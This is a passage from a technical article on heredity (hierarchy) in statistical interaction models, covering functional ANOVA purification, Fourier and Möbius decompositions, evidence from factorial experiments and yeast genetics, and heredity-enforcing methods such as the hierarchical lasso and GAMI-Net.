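3. Repeat both steps until every row and column averages zero.
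4. Subtract the average of each curve from the curve and add it to the constant.

If the model has three-way tables, the algorithm purifies those first and adds their averages to the pairwise tables. The model's output never changes, because the algorithm adds to one term whatever it subtracts from another.

Suppose a surrogate for the bicycle table has no curves, and its surface holds the four predictions, 300 and 200 at midday and 60 and 400 at 8 a.m. The row averages are 250 and 230. Subtracting them leaves 50 and −50 in the midday row and −170 and 170 in the 8 a.m. row. The columns of this new table average −60 and 60, and subtracting those leaves 110, −110, −110 and 110. These four values are the interaction in the functional ANOVA of the original table, and the subtracted averages make up the constant and the two main effects.

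One pass was enough because the weights were equal. When features are correlated, fixing the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm has to make another pass. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount still to be moved falls at least as fast as if it halved at every step, to less than a thousandth after ten steps. Hu and colleagues purify in a single step by fitting two curves to the surface together and moving both out of it. Other methods use a penalty during training to keep the surface nearly free of main effects.

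For a pair with joint density w, the finished surface meets two conditions:

∫ f_jk(x_j, x_k) w(x_j, x_k) dx_k = 0 for every value of x_j

∫ f_jk(x_j, x_k) w(x_j, x_k) dx_j = 0 for every value of x_k

These conditions are the continuous versions of "every row and column averages zero". They hold exactly when f_jk is orthogonal to every function of x_j alone and every function of x_k alone, meaning that its product with any such function averages zero over the inputs. Statisticians call this hierarchical orthogonality because it applies between a term and the lower-order terms of its own features.

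Purification can change the plots substantially. Before purification, the latitude-longitude surface in a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, but afterwards it no longer did. Fitting the curves first and then fitting the surfaces to the residuals reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lengerich and colleagues fitted a GA2M this way to predict deaths in intensive care, and purification still altered the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a variable with many interactions.

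Purification is one way to add an interaction's parents. In the OR surrogate without curves, it moves the main effects from the surface into two new curves and leaves the output unchanged. Dropping the surface because it lacked parents would have removed those main effects along with the interaction.

Overlooking this can also distort research on interactions. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a simulation study that had suggested random forests are poor at learning interactions between genetic variants. The data labelled "interaction only" came from a formula with a coefficient of 1 for the product of two variants and 0 for each variant alone. After purification, each variant has a coefficient of 0.5 and centred exclusive-or has a coefficient of 0.25. On balanced inputs, the main effects account for two-thirds of the variance. In the data labelled "synergistic", the main effects are three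 times as strong but the interaction is the same size. Lengerich and colleagues therefore interpreted the results more favourably, concluding that when interactions were equally strong, the forests were better at finding those with stronger main effects.

### The distribution of the inputs

Functional ANOVA does not depend on where a feature's zero lies, because it uses averages of the output instead of coefficients. But the weights in those averages can determine whether a main effect exists.

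Suppose a network computes x1·x2, where the features are independent, take the values −1 and +1, and both have mean μ. Its functional ANOVA is

x1·x2 = μ² + μ(x1 − μ) + μ(x2 − μ) + (x1 − μ)(x2 − μ)

The terms on the right are the constant, the two main effects and the interaction. If μ is 0, both main effects vanish and the interaction is pure. If μ is 0.2, each main effect has a variance of 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, and the interaction has a variance of 0.96² = 0.9216. The main effects then account for 0.0768 of the total variance of 0.9984, or about 7.7 per cent. In general, the main effects' share is 2μ²/(1 + μ²).

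| Inputs equal to +1 | Mean μ | Share of variance from main effects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 2.0% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 7.7% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 78% |

The network and its second difference of 4 are the same at every mean in the table, but strong heredity fails at a mean of 0 and formally holds at the others. An analyst who drops interactions without parents would therefore delete the product for a population with mean 0 and keep it for the others.

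Exact balance is also rare in a sample. With 10,000 random draws from a balanced distribution, the sample mean is typically off by about 0.01, so the main effects account for 0.02 per cent of the variance. Strong heredity then holds by accident, unless the analyst sets a threshold below which a main effect does not count. Real networks can come close to this case. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, decomposed a network trained to classify poker hands and found that main effects alone reached an R² of 0.003. This makes sense, since one card gives very little information about whether a hand contains a pair. Whether that network's interactions have parents depends on where the analyst sets the threshold.

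The bicycle table shows that even a moderate change of weights can affect whether a main effect is kept. Its four cells have counted equally so far, but a week has five working days and two weekend days. With those weights, the average prediction is 229 at midday and 303 at 8 a.m., so the main effect of time changes from −20 to +74. Its share of the variance rises from 0.6 to 9.7 per cent. The time curve now passes the one per cent cut-off that removed it earlier, and the surrogate satisfies strong heredity.

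Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weights are those of the true data distribution, but these are seldom known. They compared three substitutes: equal weights, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. The choice noticeably changed the strength of the main effects in a surrogate for COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending and guides bail decisions in the United States. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) reports that functional ANOVA can misattribute differences in outcomes between groups even in simple examples.

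### Masked inputs

For a local surrogate that masks words, the explainer has to choose the weights because there is no population of masked reviews to derive them from. The explainer often does this by choosing a basis, the set of simple functions that add up to the output. Two bases are common, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about heredity.

Write g(S) for the network's output when only the words in the set S are present. The Möbius representation gives every set of words T a coefficient m(T), which counts only if all the words in T are present:

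g(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all T contained in S

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) g(L), summed over all L contained in T

For a single word, m is the change in output when that word appears in an otherwise fully masked text. For a pair, m is the second difference.

The Fourier representation uses parity functions, which equal +1 if an even number of the words in T are present and −1 if an odd number are. With n words,

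g(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all T

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| g(S), summed over all S

For a single word, F is half the difference between the average output with the word masked and the average with it present. Both averages are taken over every way of masking the other words. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) shows that this decomposition is the functional ANOVA for independent features that are each present half the time.

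For AND, the only nonzero output is g({1,2}) = 1. That gives F({1}) = −1/4, but m({1}) = g({1}) − g(∅) = 0. For exclusive-or, g({1}) and g({2}) are both 1 and the other outputs are 0. The two cancel in F({1}), which is 0, while m({1}) is 1. The full results are:

| Function | Fourier: word 1, word 2, pair | Möbius: word 1, word 2, pair |
|---|---|---|
| AND | −1/4, −1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | −1/4, −1/4, −1/4 | 1, 1, −1 |
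| Exclusive-or | 0, 0, −1/2 | 1, 1, −2 |

AND has both parent main effects in the Fourier representation and neither in the Möbius representation. The reverse is true for exclusive-or. Of the three functions, only OR has both main effects in both representations.

The Fourier and Möbius decompositions disagree because they weight the masked inputs differently. Suppose the explainer keeps each word with probability q, independently of the others. For AND, revealing one word raises the average output by q, because that word matters only when the other is present. For exclusive-or, revealing one word changes the average output by 1 − 2q. Setting q to 1/2 gives the Fourier answers, and setting it to 0 gives the Möbius answers. AND therefore has main effects at every q except 0, and exclusive-or has them at every q except 1/2.

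*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) places both cases in a common framework. In its baseline functional ANOVA, absent features take fixed reference values instead of being averaged over. If the reference is a masked word, the result is the Möbius representation.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", in which masking "never" turns the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. If masking "fails" did the same, and masking both words made the prediction positive again, the pair would follow an exclusive-or pattern. A Fourier surrogate would then show an interaction without main effects, while a Möbius surrogate would show the same interaction with a main effect for each word.

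Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier basis because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. If each output has independent noise of variance σ², the Möbius coefficient of a pair has noise variance 4σ², because it adds and subtracts four outputs. The Fourier coefficient averages over all 2ⁿ masks, which reduces the noise variance to σ²/2ⁿ. Lower noise is a good reason to search for interactions in the Fourier basis, but it does not make that basis the right one for deciding whether an interaction has parents. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by defining its measure of hierarchy in language models on the k largest Fourier coefficients, which fixes both the basis and the threshold.

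### Shapley values and Shapley interactions

Many explanations of networks report Shapley values, which divide the output among the features by a rule from game theory. Fumagalli and colleagues relate these values to functional ANOVA. At a given input, a feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction that includes it: half of each pairwise interaction, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

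A nonzero Shapley value is therefore not evidence of a main effect. When both words are present and the reference is a fully masked text, AND has no main effects and an interaction of 1, so each word has a Shapley value of 1/2. Exclusive-or has two main effects of 1 and an interaction of −2, so each word has a Shapley value of 1 − 1 = 0. An analyst who used Shapley values to look for parents would wrongly find them for AND and miss them for exclusive-or.

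Shapley interaction indices also report the joint effects of up to k features. At k = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values, and when k equals the number of features they are the Möbius coefficients. For values in between, the index spreads interactions among more than k features over smaller sets. A single-feature term can then be nonzero because of a three-way interaction, so the definition of a parent depends on k.

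### Correlated inputs

With independent features, the weighted averages of the output give a unique functional ANOVA whose terms are all orthogonal to one another. Correlation breaks this up into several decompositions, each with its own main effects. Three of them matter here:

- The marginal decomposition averages over the other features as if they were independent of the one in question.
- The conditional decomposition averages over the values the other features tend to take when the feature in question has a given value.
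- The hierarchically orthogonal decomposition imposes the two conditions on surfaces given above, using the correlated density.

Suppose x1 and x2 are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the curve for x1 under each decomposition, first for a network that ignores x1 and then for one that multiplies the two features.

| Decomposition | Network computes x2 | Network computes x1·x2 |
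|---|---|---|
| Marginal | flat | flat |
| Conditional | 0.5·x1 | 0.5(x1² − 1) |
| Hierarchically orthogonal | flat | 0.4(x1² − 1) |

The conditional curve gives x1 a main effect in a network that never uses it, because x1 predicts x2. The conditional decomposition then needs an "interaction" of −0.5·x1 to make the terms add up, although the network is purely additive. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for models of survival time. A feature with no direct effect has a marginal effect of zero but can have a conditional effect through a correlated feature. An analyst who relies on conditional effects can therefore find parents that the network does not use.

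The product x1x2 would be a pure interaction if the features were independent, but at a correlation of 0.5 the two hierarchically orthogonal curves together account for 64 per cent of its variance. When x1 is far from zero in either direction, x2 tends to lie on the same side, so the product tends to be large and a curve in x1² can predict part of it. Hu and colleagues saw this in simulations with the same correlation, where curves for features with linear main effects and product interactions came out partly quadratic. Correlation also caused errors in the search for interacting pairs. In one simulation with eight true interactions, two of the three methods missed two of them because false pairs that resembled the stronger interactions ranked higher. The third method searched again after fitting the strong interactions and found all eight.

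For a surrogate, the marginal decomposition has the advantage of reflecting what the network computes, but it averages over combinations of inputs that may hardly ever occur, where a network's behaviour can be erratic. Hooker developed the hierarchically orthogonal version for dependent inputs in 2007 because common diagnostics can give too much weight to such regions. There is reason to prefer the marginal version when auditing which features the network uses, and Hooker's when describing its behaviour on realistic inputs.

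Hooker's decomposition is still unique if the joint density of the inputs stays above some positive minimum. For inputs in a box where this holds, Ferrere and colleagues gave an explicit basis for the decomposition. For a pair of features, each basis function is a product of two polynomials that each integrate to zero, divided by the pair's joint density. Averaging over either feature weights the function by that density, so the density cancels and the integral is zero, as the conditions on a surface require.

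Even then, the curves of different features can be correlated, so their individual shares of the variance may not sum to their joint share. In the product example, the total variance is 1.25. Each curve has a variance of 0.32, or about 26 per cent of the total, but their sum has a variance of 0.80, or 64 per cent. A threshold of 30 per cent applied to each curve separately would therefore exclude both.

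If some combinations of feature values never occur, even this decomposition is no longer unique. In their paper on categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues give the example of two yes-or-no features that are always equal. A surrogate can use either feature's curve in place of the other's and fit the data equally well. They also consider data in which two features are never both 1. On the three remaining combinations, exclusive-or equals x1 + x2, so the standard example of a pure interaction becomes a sum of two main effects.

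Their algorithm handles this by adding simple terms first and skipping any term that earlier ones can reproduce. For exclusive-or, it selects the two curves and no surface. If the surface came before the second curve, the algorithm would keep the surface and omit that curve, which is one of the interaction's parents. The order sensibly favors simplicity, but it also means the procedure partly determines whether heredity holds. The 2025 paper by the same group describes the choice of a canonical decomposition for such data as an open problem.

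The problem is common because many models convert a feature with several categories into one yes-or-no column per category. Exactly one column is 1 for any input, so most combinations of column values are impossible. Ferrere and colleagues warn that treating the columns as separate features creates fictitious interactions between them.

### What a heredity claim has to specify

A claim that an interaction has parents, or lacks them, is incomplete until it names four things.

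The first is the function, including what counts as a feature and the scale of its output. Taking logarithms can remove an interaction, and Langbein and colleagues show that undoing the logarithm in a standard survival model creates interactions. The scale can also change the size of the parents. In the bicycle table with equal weights, time accounts for 0.6 per cent of the variance of the predicted hires but 10 per cent of the variance of their logarithm.

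The claim also has to specify the reference distribution, the decomposition and the threshold for counting an effect as present. For the bicycle network, a complete claim would be: "The predicted number of hires, with the two times weighted equally and the days weighted as in a normal week, satisfies strong heredity under functional ANOVA when terms that account for less than one per cent of the variance are left out." This claim would be false if the two kinds of day were weighted equally.

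If an analyst purifies the surface and keeps all the resulting curves, these choices change how the surrogate is divided into plots but leave its output the same. If the analyst instead drops interactions that lack parents, the choices affect the output too, so two analysts who decompose the same network using different weights can end up with different functions.

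## How often interactions occur without main effects in experiments

Heredity is also an empirical claim that interactions without main effects are rare. If so, a rule that drops them loses little, whether or not one accepts the argument from shifted zeros. The statistician David Cox made a mild version of this claim in 1984, writing in a passage quoted by Bien and colleagues that large main effects are "more likely to lead to appreciable interactions" than small ones. He added, more tentatively, that the interactions of factors with larger main effects may also matter more in practice. Bien and colleagues take Cox's remark as advice on where to search when there are too many pairs to test. Under Cox's claim, an interaction between two weak factors is less likely but still possible.

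One common mechanism, in which each factor multiplies the output, would make Cox right. Suppose the output starts at 100, and one factor raises it by 50 per cent and another by 20 per cent. Together they give 180, so the second difference is 180 − 150 − 120 + 100 = 10. If the second factor raised output by only 1 per cent, the second difference would be 0.5. Here the interaction shrinks with either factor's own effect and vanishes if one of them has none. Exclusive-or has no such link, so how often interactions occur without main effects depends on how common each kind of mechanism is.

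### Counts from designed experiments

In *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) collected 113 measured responses from 46 full factorial experiments, which test every combination of the factors' levels. They used Lenth's method, which needs no repeated runs, to decide which effects were active. The method assumes that most effects are inactive, estimates the noise from the typical size of the smaller effects, and classifies an effect as active if it clearly exceeds that noise.

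By this standard, 41 per cent of main effects and 11 per cent of two-factor interactions (63 of 569) were active. Interactions were active in 33 per cent of pairs where both factors had active main effects, 4.5 per cent where only one did and 0.48 per cent where neither did.

Deciding whether to drop interactions without active parents requires the reverse figure, the share of active interactions that have no active parents. That share depends on how common pairs with zero, one and two active parents are. The table below assumes that each main effect is active independently with probability 0.41.

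| Active parents | Share of all pairs | Rate of active interactions | Product | Share of active interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.41² = 16.8% | 33% | 5.5% | 70% |
| One | 2 × 0.41 × 0.59 = 48.4% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 28% |
| Neither | 0.59² = 34.8% | 0.48% | 0.2% | 2% |

The products add up to about 8 per cent, less than the 11 per cent that Li and colleagues observed, so the independence assumption is not quite right. If all the published rates come from the same 569 pairs, only one set of whole numbers fits them: 53 active interactions among about 160 pairs with two active parents, 9 among about 200 pairs with one, and 1 among about 208 pairs with none. These three groups would then contain 84, 14 and 2 per cent of the active interactions.

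Either way, about 2 per cent of the active interactions have no active parent, but on this reconstruction that is a single interaction. Even if the pairs were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.48 per cent rate would extend to about 2.6 per cent.

Li and colleagues also gave reasons why their sample might overstate how often heredity holds. Experimenters had often screened the factors beforehand. Screening usually tests for main effects, so a factor that acts only through interactions would tend to be dropped before the full experiment.

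Experimenters also tend to vary factors over narrow ranges, where most smooth responses are nearly linear. Halving the range of both factors roughly halves their main effects but cuts their interaction to a quarter. And experts choose variables that make a system simple. An engineer who knows that the ratio of two flows matters will vary the ratio directly, so an interaction between the flows never appears in the data.

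### Response surface experiments

*A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, by Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, addresses questions that the 2006 study could not answer. Response surface designs test each factor at three or more levels, so they can estimate curvature. The meta-analysis covers 263 responses from 134 papers, selected from about 24,000 search results for 1990–2014, and counts an effect as active if its p-value was below 0.05.

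Of the active interactions, 65 per cent had two active parents, 30 per cent had one and 5 per cent had none. But 58 per cent of main effects were active, more than in the earlier study, so many interactions would have had active parents by chance. If interactions were independent of main effects, the shares would be about 34, 49 and 18 per cent. The association is real, but weaker than the 65 per cent figure alone suggests.

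These shares count only linear effects as parents. A factor whose best setting lies in the middle of its range can have a strong quadratic effect and no linear one, and 27 per cent of the active quadratic effects were of this kind. A curve in a GA2M would show both linear and quadratic effects. If either effect counts as a parent, regrouping the categories that Weese and colleagues report gives 82 per cent of active interactions with two parents, 15 per cent with one and 3 per cent with none. Some apparent violations of heredity therefore occur because main effects are defined too narrowly.

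Other cases come from small experiments. JMP's *Fundamental principles of factorial effects in designed experiments* cites Li and colleagues as evidence for heredity but notes that many or even most effects become significant with enough runs. A report that an interaction has no active parent therefore often means that no parent effect was large enough for the experiment to detect.

Weese and colleagues list three caveats. They could sample only published experiments with fully reported data, researchers may leave disappointing experiments unpublished, and several responses from one experiment may not be independent.

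Pooling experiments could also exaggerate the association in both studies. A precise experiment detects more effects of every kind, so active interactions and active main effects would appear in the same experiments even if they were unrelated within each one. Genetic crosses reduce this problem because geneticists can test very many pairs in one population, with the same noise for all pairs.

### Interactions between genes

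When geneticists cross two strains of yeast, each offspring inherits one parent's variant at every locus, or position in the genome. A locus has an additive effect if offspring with one variant differ on average from those with the other. Since each variant occurs in about half the offspring, the additive effect is close to the functional ANOVA main effect with balanced weights. Nobody chose the loci for being simple or influential, so two of the caveats about engineering experiments don't apply.

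*Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* (Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues, 2015) measured 20 growth traits in 4,390 offspring of a laboratory strain and a vineyard strain. It searched all pairs of markers, whether or not the loci had additive effects, and found 205 interactions. Both loci had significant additive effects in 153 of these, one did in 36 and neither did in 16. The search allowed a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, so about 20 of the 205 interactions could be false, possibly including some of the 16.

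Their variance estimates show a larger difference between strong and weak heredity. All pairwise interactions together accounted for a median of 9.2 per cent of the variation in a trait. Interactions with at least one additive locus accounted for about the same amount (9.4 per cent), but those between two additive loci for only 4.5 per cent. In this cross, weak heredity would have excluded almost none of the interaction variance, while strong heredity would have excluded about half. That loss is larger than one would expect from the count of 153 out of 205, probably because the many interactions too weak to detect individually more often involve a locus with no detectable effect of its own.

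*Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* describes a similar search in a cross of the same two strains, with the activity of individual genes as the outcome. The search found 387 interactions, and at least 84 per cent of the interacting markers had additive effects. The geneticists then looked for interacting pairs with no additive effect at either locus, using strict criteria meant to exclude hidden additive effects, and found only three. In each, offspring with both variants from the same parent resembled one another and differed from offspring with one variant from each parent, which is the exclusive-or pattern. These interactions explained 2.6 to 3.6 per cent of the variance, slightly more than the median interacting pair.

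The same work illustrates how Cox's remark can guide a search for interactions. Testing only pairs with at least one additive locus raised the number of detected interactions from 387 to 784, and testing only pairs in which both loci were additive raised it to 1,464, because fewer tests allow a less strict threshold.

### When "no separate effect" means something else

In synthetic lethality, two mutations, such as gene deletions, are harmless or mild on their own but kill the cell together. This is the AND function of the previous section, and it is a pure interaction only if effects are measured from the unmutated strain. Suppose growth is 1 in the unmutated strain and in both single mutants, and 0 in the double mutant. Neither mutation alone changes the growth of the unmutated strain, but when all four genotypes are weighted equally, each mutation lowers average growth from 1 to 0.5.

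Even with that reference point, Cox's remark holds up well. *Conserved rules govern genetic interaction degree across species* (Koch, Costanzo and colleagues, 2012) compared how much deleting a gene slows growth with how many negative interactions the gene has, meaning double mutants that do worse than expected from the single mutants. The correlation was 0.75 in budding yeast and 0.48 in fission yeast, whose lineages separated some 500 million years ago. Of the 16 gene properties examined, the effect of the deletion on growth was the best predictor of the number of negative interactions in both species.

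### Contrary cases and biased searches

The pattern varies between organisms. *Genetic Insight into Yield-Associated Traits of Wheat Grown in Multiple Rain-Fed Environments* reports that 52 to 100 per cent of interacting loci, depending on the trait, had no significant additive effect. *Interaction models matter* describes rat data in which loci with main effects interact with loci that have none, which is consistent with weak heredity but violates strong heredity.

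Limited statistical power could explain part of the wheat result. When Bloom and colleagues expanded their yeast panel from 1,008 to 4,390 offspring, they detected about four times as many additive loci per trait. In the smaller panel, most of those loci would have counted as having no effect. It is uncertain whether the wheat study missed additive loci in the same way, and its result is a reason not to treat the yeast figures as universal.

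Other studies assumed heredity, so they cannot count as evidence for it. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* covers 291,273 people and 53 traits, but tests only variants already associated with the trait in question. All 16 of its most robust signals therefore involve a variant with a main effect. *GAMETES*, which presents software for simulating pure interactions, makes the more general point that an incomplete search can use main effects to find interactions, but cannot find pure interactions this way because they have no main effects. Pure interactions are therefore rare in the published record partly because of how people search, so the full searches in yeast are more informative.

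The latest of these, *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (Cromie, Lo and colleagues, 2026), also shows the limits of searching among known parents. They crossed eight yeast strains and measured growth in ten conditions. Interactions were common but weak, explaining a median of 1.5 per cent of the variance. Only two conditions, cadmium and galactose, had any that explained more than 5 per cent, and in both a single locus had a very large effect of its own, as Cox would have expected.

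On ordinary glucose medium, genetic differences explained at least 95 per cent of the variation in growth, but additive effects explained only 38 per cent. Strong heredity allows only interactions between loci already in the additive models, and adding these barely improved predictions, so they captured little of the gap.

### What kind of prior this supports

The table gives the share of active interactions with each number of active parents. Its rows use different definitions of "active", so only the broad pattern can be compared across them.

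| Evidence | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, assuming independence | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Li and colleagues, reconstructed counts | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Weese and colleagues, linear effects | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Weese and colleagues, linear or quadratic effects | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Bloom and colleagues | 75% | 18% | 8% |

In these data, enforcing strong heredity by dropping interactions would remove 16 to 35 per cent of the active interactions, and enforcing weak heredity the same way would remove 2 to 8 per cent. Adding the missing main effects instead would keep all the active interactions.

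Strong heredity therefore describes these experiments poorly as a hard rule, while weak heredity describes them fairly well. A graded prior fits better than either. The rates Li and colleagues found could serve directly as the probabilities in Chipman's scheme: 0.33 with two active parents, about 0.045 with one and about 0.005 with none. The last is close to the 0.01 that Chipman suggested for relaxed versions of the rule.

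Given these rates, an interaction with no active parents needs a likelihood ratio about a hundred times as large as one with two active parents to be equally convincing. The factor is closer to twenty if the true rate is nearer the top of its confidence interval. Ordinary data can provide enough evidence to overcome either factor, but some methods that build heredity into the fitting don't allow this.

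The prior is best supported for variables like those in the experiments, which experts picked because each was likely to matter and varied over a modest range with balanced levels. The yeast results also support it for variables that nobody picked, though each of those is still a physical difference that can speed up or slow down growth by itself.

The heredity assumption has much less support for variables that matter mainly in comparison with one another. The cards in a poker hand are an extreme case, as in the network that Ferrere and colleagues decomposed. An analyst who applied the rates from factorial experiments to poker would start with odds of about two hundred to one against the interactions that determine the value of a hand.

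## Methods that enforce heredity and their effect on spurious interactions

Most interactions in the experiments above have at least one active parent, so an analyst with too little data to test every pair reliably can use heredity to shorten the list of candidates. With few noisy samples and thousands of candidate pairs, some pairs will fit the noise by chance, and a shorter list contains fewer of these false pairs.

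Suppose the earlier example, with 100 features and six selected main effects, has 100 samples and no real interactions. The table shows how many pairs would still pass a test at the 1 per cent level, and how strongly the best-fitting pair would typically correlate with the noise.

| Rule | Candidate pairs | False pairs expected at 1% | Typical strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,950 | 50 | 0.37 |
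| Weak heredity | 579 | 6 | 0.32 |
| Strong heredity | 15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A real interaction with a correlation of 0.3 would usually stand out among 15 candidates but not among 4,950. A shorter list of candidates therefore also makes real interactions easier to detect, as long as the list includes them.

Any short list would contain fewer false pairs. An analyst who drew 15 pairs at random would include just as few, but would miss nearly all the real interactions. Heredity does better than a random draw only if pairs with active parents interact more often than other pairs, as they did in the factorial experiments that Li and colleagues collected.

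Penalizing large coefficients only partly solves the problem. *LIT-LVM* (2025) notes that feature pairs often outnumber samples, and that a model that includes them all can overfit even with a lasso penalty, which sets small coefficients to zero. According to *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, a lasso on all pairs also tends to favour spurious interactions over true main effects.

### A higher price for interactions without parents

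The lasso minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Bien and colleagues build heredity into it by giving each feature a budget for its interactions:

Σ_k |Θ_jk| ≤ |β_j|

Here β_j is the main-effect coefficient of feature j, and Θ_jk is the coefficient of its interaction with feature k. If β_1 is 2, the interactions of feature 1 can have a total size of at most 2, and a feature with no main effect can have no interactions. Each interaction counts toward the limits of both its features, which enforces strong heredity. The constraint builds Cox's remark into the model by allowing larger interactions for features with larger main effects.

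This condition is hard to optimize, so Bien and colleagues relax it. Their hierarchical lasso is equivalent to minimizing

½ · squared error + λ Σ_j max(|β_j|, Σ_k |Θ_jk|) + λ Σ_{j<k} |Θ_jk|

In the formula, an interaction whose parents both have large main effects does not change the middle term, so its penalty is λ per unit, as in the ordinary lasso. Each parent without a main effect adds another λ per unit. In the weak version, one parent with a large main effect is enough to avoid the extra penalty. The table lists the penalty per unit.

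| Parents with large main effects | Lasso on all pairs | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | λ | λ | λ |
| One | λ | λ | 2λ |
| Neither | λ | 3λ | 3λ |

A main effect adds less to the penalty when its feature also has interactions. If those interactions have a total size of 2, for example, a main effect of up to 2 adds nothing. The method therefore shrinks some interactions more than the ordinary lasso does, and some main effects less. Bien and colleagues also show that main effects included only because heredity requires them do not add to the model's degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely it can fit the noise.

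The hierarchical lasso thus combines the two repairs. A strong interaction can enter the model despite the higher penalty and bring its parents with it, while a weak one drops out. The method resembles Chipman's relaxed priors more than a hard rule, because enough evidence can overcome the lack of parents.

Bien and colleagues also used real data to test whether heredity reduces the number of features that must be measured. They classified 572 olive oils by region from the concentrations of eight fatty acids. With five nonzero coefficients, the hierarchical lasso used four of the acids on average, and the lasso on all pairs used six.

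In data on six HIV drugs, with more than 200 mutation sites each, the weak version usually predicted resistance to five of the drugs better than the all-pairs lasso did when both used the same number of measured sites. When each method could use as many sites as it needed, no method was best for every drug, and a model with only main effects appeared best for several.

### Four simulated truths

Bien and colleagues used simulations to test when heredity helps. Each data set had 100 samples and 30 features, so the 435 feature pairs outnumbered the samples. When the true process had both main effects and interactions, the main effects accounted for about three-quarters of the signal.

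A simulation study compared the hierarchical lasso with a lasso on all pairs and a lasso on main effects alone, along with stepwise versions of all three, which add one term at a time. The hierarchical stepwise version considers a pair only after both its main effects have entered. The study used knowledge of the true process to choose the tuning that predicted best for each method, so the results show how well each method could do with ideal tuning.

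- **Every interaction has both parents.** The two hierarchical methods predicted best.
- **Only features without main effects interact.** The hierarchical lasso still predicted better than the lasso on all pairs.
- **There are interactions but no main effects.** The lasso on all pairs predicted better than the hierarchical lasso and found more of the true interactions.
- **There are main effects but no interactions.** The methods restricted to main effects did best, along with hierarchical stepwise. Both hierarchical methods beat the all-pairs methods.

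The second result surprised Bien and colleagues because the true process violated heredity in every interaction. They explain that the 435 products crowded out many of the main effects in the all-pairs lasso. The hierarchical lasso found more main effects because it penalized them less, but the all-pairs lasso identified more of the true interactions. A model can therefore predict well under a false heredity assumption and still be poor at identifying which features interact.

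In the second and third scenarios, the hierarchical lasso also predicted outcomes and identified interactions better than hierarchical stepwise, which performed much like a model with main effects alone. Hierarchical stepwise selects main effects without accounting for interactions. The hierarchical lasso fits both together, so an interaction can be included because of its own strength.

### Filtering pairs after a main-effect stage

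GAMI-Net, the model of Yang and colleagues, applies weak heredity as a filter between two stages of training. It has three stages in all:

1. Train a small network for each main effect and rank the resulting curves by variance. Add them one at a time, tracking the error on held-out data, and keep the shortest list whose error is within 1 per cent of the lowest.
2. Consider only pairs with at least one parent on that list. Rank them by how much of the remaining error each can explain, train surfaces for the top 20 while the curves stay fixed, and prune the surfaces in the same way.
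3. Retrain all the remaining curves and surfaces together.

During the last two stages, a penalty called marginal clarity discourages a surface from repeating what its parents' curves already show. For a curve h_j and a surface f_jk, it is proportional to

|(1/n) Σ h_j(x_j) f_jk(x_j, x_k)|

where the sum runs over the n training samples. This is a looser condition than purification, because it measures overlap only with the fitted curve, not with every possible function of x_j. It also does not apply to a parent that the first stage removed, so the surface can absorb whatever small main effect that parent had.

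Yang and colleagues tested GAMI-Net on simulated data with 100 inputs, of which six mattered:

y = 8(x1 − ½)² + 0.1·exp(−8x2 + 4) + 3·sin(2π·x3·x4) + b(x5, x6) + noise

Here b is a bump-shaped function and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 samples, GAMI-Net recovered the correct structure of six main effects and two interactions. The heredity filter was then removed, on this data set and on two real ones. The last column of the table below shows how many pairs weak heredity would rule out, calculated from the number of main effects in the displayed fits.

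| Data and measure of test performance | With heredity | Without heredity | Pairs ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, root-mean-square error | 1.044 | 1.045 | 4,371 of 4,950 |
| Bank marketing, AUC (%) | 93.33 | 93.33 | 10 of 120 |
| Bicycle hire, root-mean-square error | 53.68 | 53.68 | 3 of 66 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that heredity makes the model easier to interpret and narrows the search without a significant loss of accuracy. The real data sets are weak evidence for this, because the filter had little to remove. In the simulation it removed most of the pairs, but both true interactions had parent main effects. Although the formula has no separate terms for x3, x4, x5 and x6, each of them has a main effect after averaging over the others. The simulation therefore did not test what happens to a pure interaction.

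The comparison is also not a good test of protection against false pairs. Yang and colleagues ran it only with 10,000 samples, where chance correlations are small. With 1,000 samples, GAMI-Net's error was 1.712, well above the noise level of 1, so a filter could have made more difference there. They also measured only accuracy and marginal clarity, and did not count the false pairs in each version.

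### Ranking pairs without a heredity filter

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used implementation of the method of Lou and colleagues, and it ranks pairs of features with the four-quadrant model described earlier. Hu and colleagues explain that it builds its curves and surfaces from small decision trees. It has no heredity filter, but it satisfies strong heredity because it keeps the curve for every feature.

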